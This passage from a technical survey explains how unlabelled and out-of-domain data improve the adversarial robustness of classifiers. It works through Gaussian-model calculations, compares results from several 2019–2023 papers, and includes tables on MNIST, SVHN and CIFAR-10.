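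The gap also depends on how the noise is distributed. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with the class vector slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need about $\sqrt d$ times more labels to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one label is enough. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding such a rounding layer to a network reduced the number of MNIST images it needed for robustness, but the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may partly explain why the networks in the digit transfers were so much more robust on MNIST than on SVHN.

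### Self-training with unlabelled inputs

In the numerical case, a single label already gives a classifier that is right on 99% of clean inputs. It can act as a teacher. Three papers of 2019 had this idea independently, and two of them analyse nearly the same algorithm:

1. Average the labelled inputs to get $\hat w$, as above.
2. Give every unlabelled input $\tilde x_i$ the pseudo-label $\tilde y_i=\mathrm{sgn}\langle\hat w,\tilde x_i\rangle$.
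3. Average again, now over the $\tilde n$ pseudo-labelled inputs: $\tilde w=\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_i\tilde y_i\tilde x_i$.

Let $\eta$ be the teacher's clean risk. A correct pseudo-label contributes $+\mu$ to the average $\tilde w$ and a wrong one contributes $-\mu$, so the signal in $\tilde w$ is about $(1-2\eta)\mu$, while the noise still has size $\sigma/\sqrt{\tilde n}$. The pseudo-labelled inputs are therefore about as informative as $(1-2\eta)^2\tilde n$ correctly labelled ones. The average is also biased towards the teacher's direction, and more data do not remove this bias. Its length is at most $0.8\sigma$, which is small compared with the length $\sqrt d$ of $\mu$ when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$.

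In the numerical example, one label and 20 unlabelled inputs give a robust risk of about 0.13%, compared with 0.11% for 20 labels. Even if the teacher were wrong on a third of all inputs, training would need only nine times as many unlabelled inputs.

The other two papers are by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*. The guarantees of all three hold once the dimension is large enough:

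| Result | Noise $\sigma$ | Labels | Unlabelled inputs | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | $(n_0d)^{1/4}$ | $n_0$ | $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ | 0.1% |
| Uesato and colleagues | at most $d^{1/4}/32$ | 1 | order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ | 1% |
| Zhai and colleagues | order $d^{1/4}$ | 1 | order $d$ | 1% |

In the first row, $n_0$ is a number of labels that gives a clean risk of at most 1/3. Learning from labelled examples alone would take $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ of them, so the proof requires 72 times as many inputs when they are unlabelled. Most of that factor comes from rounding in the proof. The guarantee also cannot hold at $d=784$ with $n_0=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, because $\sigma$ is then 5.3 and the best possible robust risk for the all-ones mean is 0.4%, which is above the guaranteed level.

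For this result, Zhai and colleagues compute the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to $\mu$ or $-\mu$, and use the one label to choose the sign. They do not use pseudo-labels. Their order $d$ is only an upper bound on the data needed, so it does not show that the method needs more data than self-training.

A version of the teacher inequality also holds for arbitrary distributions, with the classifier as its own teacher. The worst-case disagreement needs no labels, but the theorem defines it over the whole population. The theorem does not bound the number of unlabelled inputs a learner needs to estimate that disagreement, and the extra complexity due to the adversary appears in that number.

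In experiments with neural networks, too, the additional inputs mattered more than their labels. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues trained a network on 73,000 labelled images, and it reached 75.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. Adding 531,000 images with pseudo-labels raised this to 86.0%, and using the true labels of those images gave 86.4%. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without them. These images involved some supervision, because a classifier trained partly on CIFAR-10 labels had selected them from a much larger collection.

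Uesato and colleagues reached 32.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using only 4,000 labels. Adding the remaining training images without labels raised this to 54.1%, and adding them with labels raised it to 55.5%. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, the corresponding figures were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. The unlabelled images therefore gave 94% and 91% of the improvement from full labels, slightly less than the paper's claim of "over 95%".

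### Few labels without a Gaussian assumption

Robust learning can need fewer labels than inputs for general classes as well. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability*, bound the number of labels using a modified VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while keeping the label constant on the ε-ball around each input. It is never larger than the ordinary VC dimension. If some member of $H$ has robust risk 0 and unlabelled inputs are plentiful, the number of labels needed is proportional to this modified dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

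An example on the line shows how large the difference can be. The inputs form $k$ pairs, $a_i$ and $b_i=a_i+1.5\varepsilon$, with the pairs far enough apart that balls overlap only within a pair. For each pair, a classifier in $H$ either outputs 1 on the whole ball around $a_i$ and 0 on the rest of the ball around $b_i$, or outputs 0 on the whole ball around $b_i$ and 1 on the rest of the ball around $a_i$. $H$ contains every combination of these choices.

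No classifier in $H$ gives the whole ball of $a_i$ the label 0, or the whole ball of $b_i$ the label 1. So if some member of $H$ has robust risk 0, every $a_i$ that occurs has label 1 and every $b_i$ that occurs has label 0. The modified dimension is 0, and the learner needs no labels.

The learner does need inputs. Suppose a separate coin toss for each of the $k$ pairs decides which member occurs, and the resulting $k$ inputs are equally likely. Where the two balls overlap, the correct output depends on which member occurs. After $k/2$ examples the learner must still guess for at least half the pairs, so its expected robust risk is at least 1/4. Here, as in the Gaussian model, the extra examples that robustness requires can all be unlabelled.

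### Unlabelled inputs from another domain

So far the unlabelled inputs have followed the same distribution as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues relax this assumption slightly by letting only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled inputs carry signal, while the rest are noise centred at zero. The signal in the average shrinks to $\alpha(1-2\eta)\mu$, so self-training needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled inputs, or four times as many when half of them are irrelevant.

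*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) takes its labelled examples from the domain on which the classifier will be tested and all its unlabelled inputs from a second domain. This is the reverse of unsupervised domain adaptation. (Zhun Deng, the first author, is not the Deng associated with the digit transfers.)

Their measure of the shift compares class means. If the tested domain has means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the other domain has $\tilde\mu_1$ and $\tilde\mu_2$, then

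$$d_\nu=\max_{i=1,2}\frac{\|\tilde\mu_i-\mu_i\|_2}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|_2}.$$

If $d_\nu$ is below some constant $c_0\le1/4$, a fixed number of labels and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d\log d$ unlabelled inputs give a robust risk of at most 1% in high dimension. The second domain can be non-Gaussian as long as its tails are about as light as a Gaussian's. The theorem also covers data produced by passing Gaussian noise through a smooth function.

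Another theorem shows that the worst second domain with $d_\nu\ge1/2$ leads to a robust risk of at least 49%. This does not mean that every such domain is harmful, since the theorem sets no upper limit on $d_\nu$ and includes domains whose class means point in entirely unrelated directions. The theorems do not cover values of $d_\nu$ between $c_0$ and 1/2.

The measure $d_\nu$ is also a rough guide, because it depends on the length of the mean vector, while the predictions of a linear classifier through the origin depend only on the direction of its weights. If the second domain has means $\pm\mu/2$, then $d_\nu$ is 1/2, yet self-training still finds the right direction. If instead 196 of the 784 coordinates of $\mu$ change sign in the numerical case, $d_\nu$ is again 1/2, but self-training converges to a classifier with a clean risk of 0.002% and a robust risk of 50%.

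Deng, Zhang and colleagues also claim that inputs from a shifted domain can be better than inputs from the tested domain. In their example, every coordinate of the mean is $2\varepsilon$ in the tested domain and $\varepsilon$ in the shifted one. The two means point in the same direction, so both classifiers have the same limit, and by the formulas above the weaker signal in the shifted domain should only make the estimate noisier.

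The claim is true in other cases. Suppose half of the 784 coordinates of $\mu$ are 1 and the other half are 0.3, which is less than the budget of 0.5. The adversary can reverse the weak coordinates, so a robust classifier should ignore them. With $\sigma=3.4$, unlimited inputs from the tested domain give $w=\mu$ and a robust risk of 0.7%. Inputs from a domain where the weak coordinates are 0 give a risk of 0.2%, and $d_\nu$ is only 0.15.

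A domain that is far away by this measure may still be useful for finding which coordinates matter. If the class means differ in the same $k$ coordinates in both domains, and by enough to detect, the learner can find these coordinates from the unlabelled inputs and discard the others. The number of labels it needs then grows with $\sqrt k$ instead of $\sqrt d$. For $k=49$ and $d=784$, that means 7 labels instead of 28, up to constants and logarithms.

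Deng, Zhang and colleagues collected 500,000 images from a search engine by keyword. The predictions of a network trained on CIFAR-10 matched the keywords for only 68% of them. Adding the images to the training data with pseudo-labels gave a robust accuracy of 58.8% on CIFAR-10. This is higher than TRADES without extra data but lower than the 62.5% that Carmon and colleagues reached with images selected to resemble CIFAR-10. However, the two papers tuned their attacks separately. On SVHN, adding more noise to the extra images reduced their benefit.

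### Self-training combined with distributional robustness

Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, keep the same arrangement of labels but use the unlabelled inputs differently. For a loss $\ell$ and a cost $c(z,x)$ of moving $x$ to $z$, they define

$$\varphi_\gamma(x,y;\theta)=\sup_z\,[\,\ell(z,y;\theta)-\gamma\,c(z,x)\,].$$

The adversary may move an input any distance but incurs a penalty at the rate $\gamma$ for doing so. Training minimises the average of $\varphi_\gamma$ over the labelled examples plus a multiple of its average over the unlabelled examples, which the current model labels.

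If $\ell$ counts errors, $c$ is Euclidean distance and the classifier is linear, $\varphi_\gamma$ is a ramp loss that reaches 0 at distance $1/\gamma$ from the decision boundary. For an unlabelled input, the model's own prediction serves as the label, so the loss depends only on the input's distance from the boundary. Minimising the second average therefore moves the boundary away from regions where inputs are dense, which helps if the classes form separate clusters.

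Let $\alpha$ be the Wasserstein distance between the inputs of the two domains. (The abstract speaks of total variation, but the theorems use Wasserstein distance.) For two Gaussian classes, $n$ labels and $\tilde n$ unlabelled inputs, the excess of the expected $\varphi_\gamma$ over the best linear classifier is, up to constants and confidence terms,

$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac dn\left(\alpha\big(\|\mu\|_2^2+\sigma^2\big)+\sqrt{\frac{d}{2\tilde n+n}}\right)}+\frac1{\sqrt n}.$$

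Labels alone would give order $\sqrt{d/n}$. More unlabelled inputs reduce the inner square root, but the term with $\alpha$ remains.

A corollary for clean risk gives the method a better guarantee than ordinary training if the shift $\alpha$ is at most of order $d/n$ and $\tilde n$ is at least of order $n^2/d$. Making the number of labels independent of dimension requires $\alpha$ at most of order $1/d$ and $\tilde n$ at least of order $d^3$, which is about 480 million for $d=784$. These conditions treat the length of $\mu$ as a constant. In the scaling of Schmidt and colleagues, where $\|\mu\|_2^2=d$, the shift would have to shrink like $1/d^2$.

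Deng, Zhang and colleagues allow a far larger shift. In the numerical case, if $c_0$ is as large as 1/4, the condition $d_\nu<1/4$ lets symmetric class means move by up to 14, which is half the length of $\mu$, provided their own length stays the same. However, Saberi and colleagues do not need well-separated classes, and they show how labelled and unlabelled inputs trade off at finite sample sizes.

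Their simulation suggests that the conditions are too strict. In 200 dimensions, ten labelled examples gave a clean accuracy of 59%. Adding 10,000 unlabelled inputs raised it to 82% without a shift and to 81% with a shift half as long as $\mu$.

The cost in these theorems is Euclidean, so the result needs a conversion before it says anything about an ℓ∞ attack. If an ℓ∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$ succeeds, the input was misclassified or lay within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ of the boundary, and its loss is at least $1-\gamma\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Hence

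$$\tilde R(\theta)\le\frac{\mathbb E\,\varphi_\gamma(x,y;\theta)}{1-\gamma\varepsilon\sqrt d}\qquad\text{for }\gamma<\frac1{\varepsilon\sqrt d}.$$

For $d=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\gamma$ has to be below 1/14.

### Labels from the source, unlabelled inputs from the target

The same calculation applies to unsupervised domain adaptation with the domains exchanged. The teacher is now trained on the source and labels target inputs. If its clean target risk is $\eta$, the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its pseudo-label, is about $(1-2\eta)\mu_T$ plus noise, where $\mu_T$ is the target's own mean. The shift makes the pseudo-labels less accurate, but self-training still converges to almost the right direction.

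The table compares the two arrangements in the numerical case. The mean of the judged domain is all ones, and the mean of the other domain has −1 in some coordinates. The third column assumes unlimited unlabelled inputs from the other domain. The fourth assumes one labelled example from the other domain and 100 unlabelled inputs from the judged domain.

| Reversed coordinates | $d_\nu$ | Robust risk, unlabelled inputs from the other domain | Robust risk, label from the other domain |
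|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002% | 0.005% |
| 49 | 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 2.2% | 0.006% |
| 196 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.009% |

With 196 reversed coordinates, the teacher in the last column is wrong on about 12% of clean target inputs and about 98% under attack, but its student is almost perfect. The teacher inequality would guarantee only an error of at most about 25%, because it allows for a student that copies the teacher's mistakes. This student is a linear average and cannot copy them, because they are scattered over both clouds and largely cancel.

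This tolerance depends on the teacher being right more often than wrong on the target, which the learner cannot check without target labels. Replacing $\mu_T$ with $-\mu_T$ reverses every label, as in the earlier example on the unit interval, and self-training then produces a classifier that is wrong on nearly every input. When the labels come from the domain where the classifier is evaluated, as in the theorems of Deng, Zhang and colleagues, even one label is usually enough to rule out this reversal.

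The cancellation of the teacher's mistakes is also specific to the Gaussian model. A teacher applied to a new domain of real images tends to confuse particular classes, and a neural network trained on its labels can learn those confusions. The Gaussian results give no reason to expect that more unlabelled SVHN images would correct the errors an MNIST-trained network makes on SVHN.
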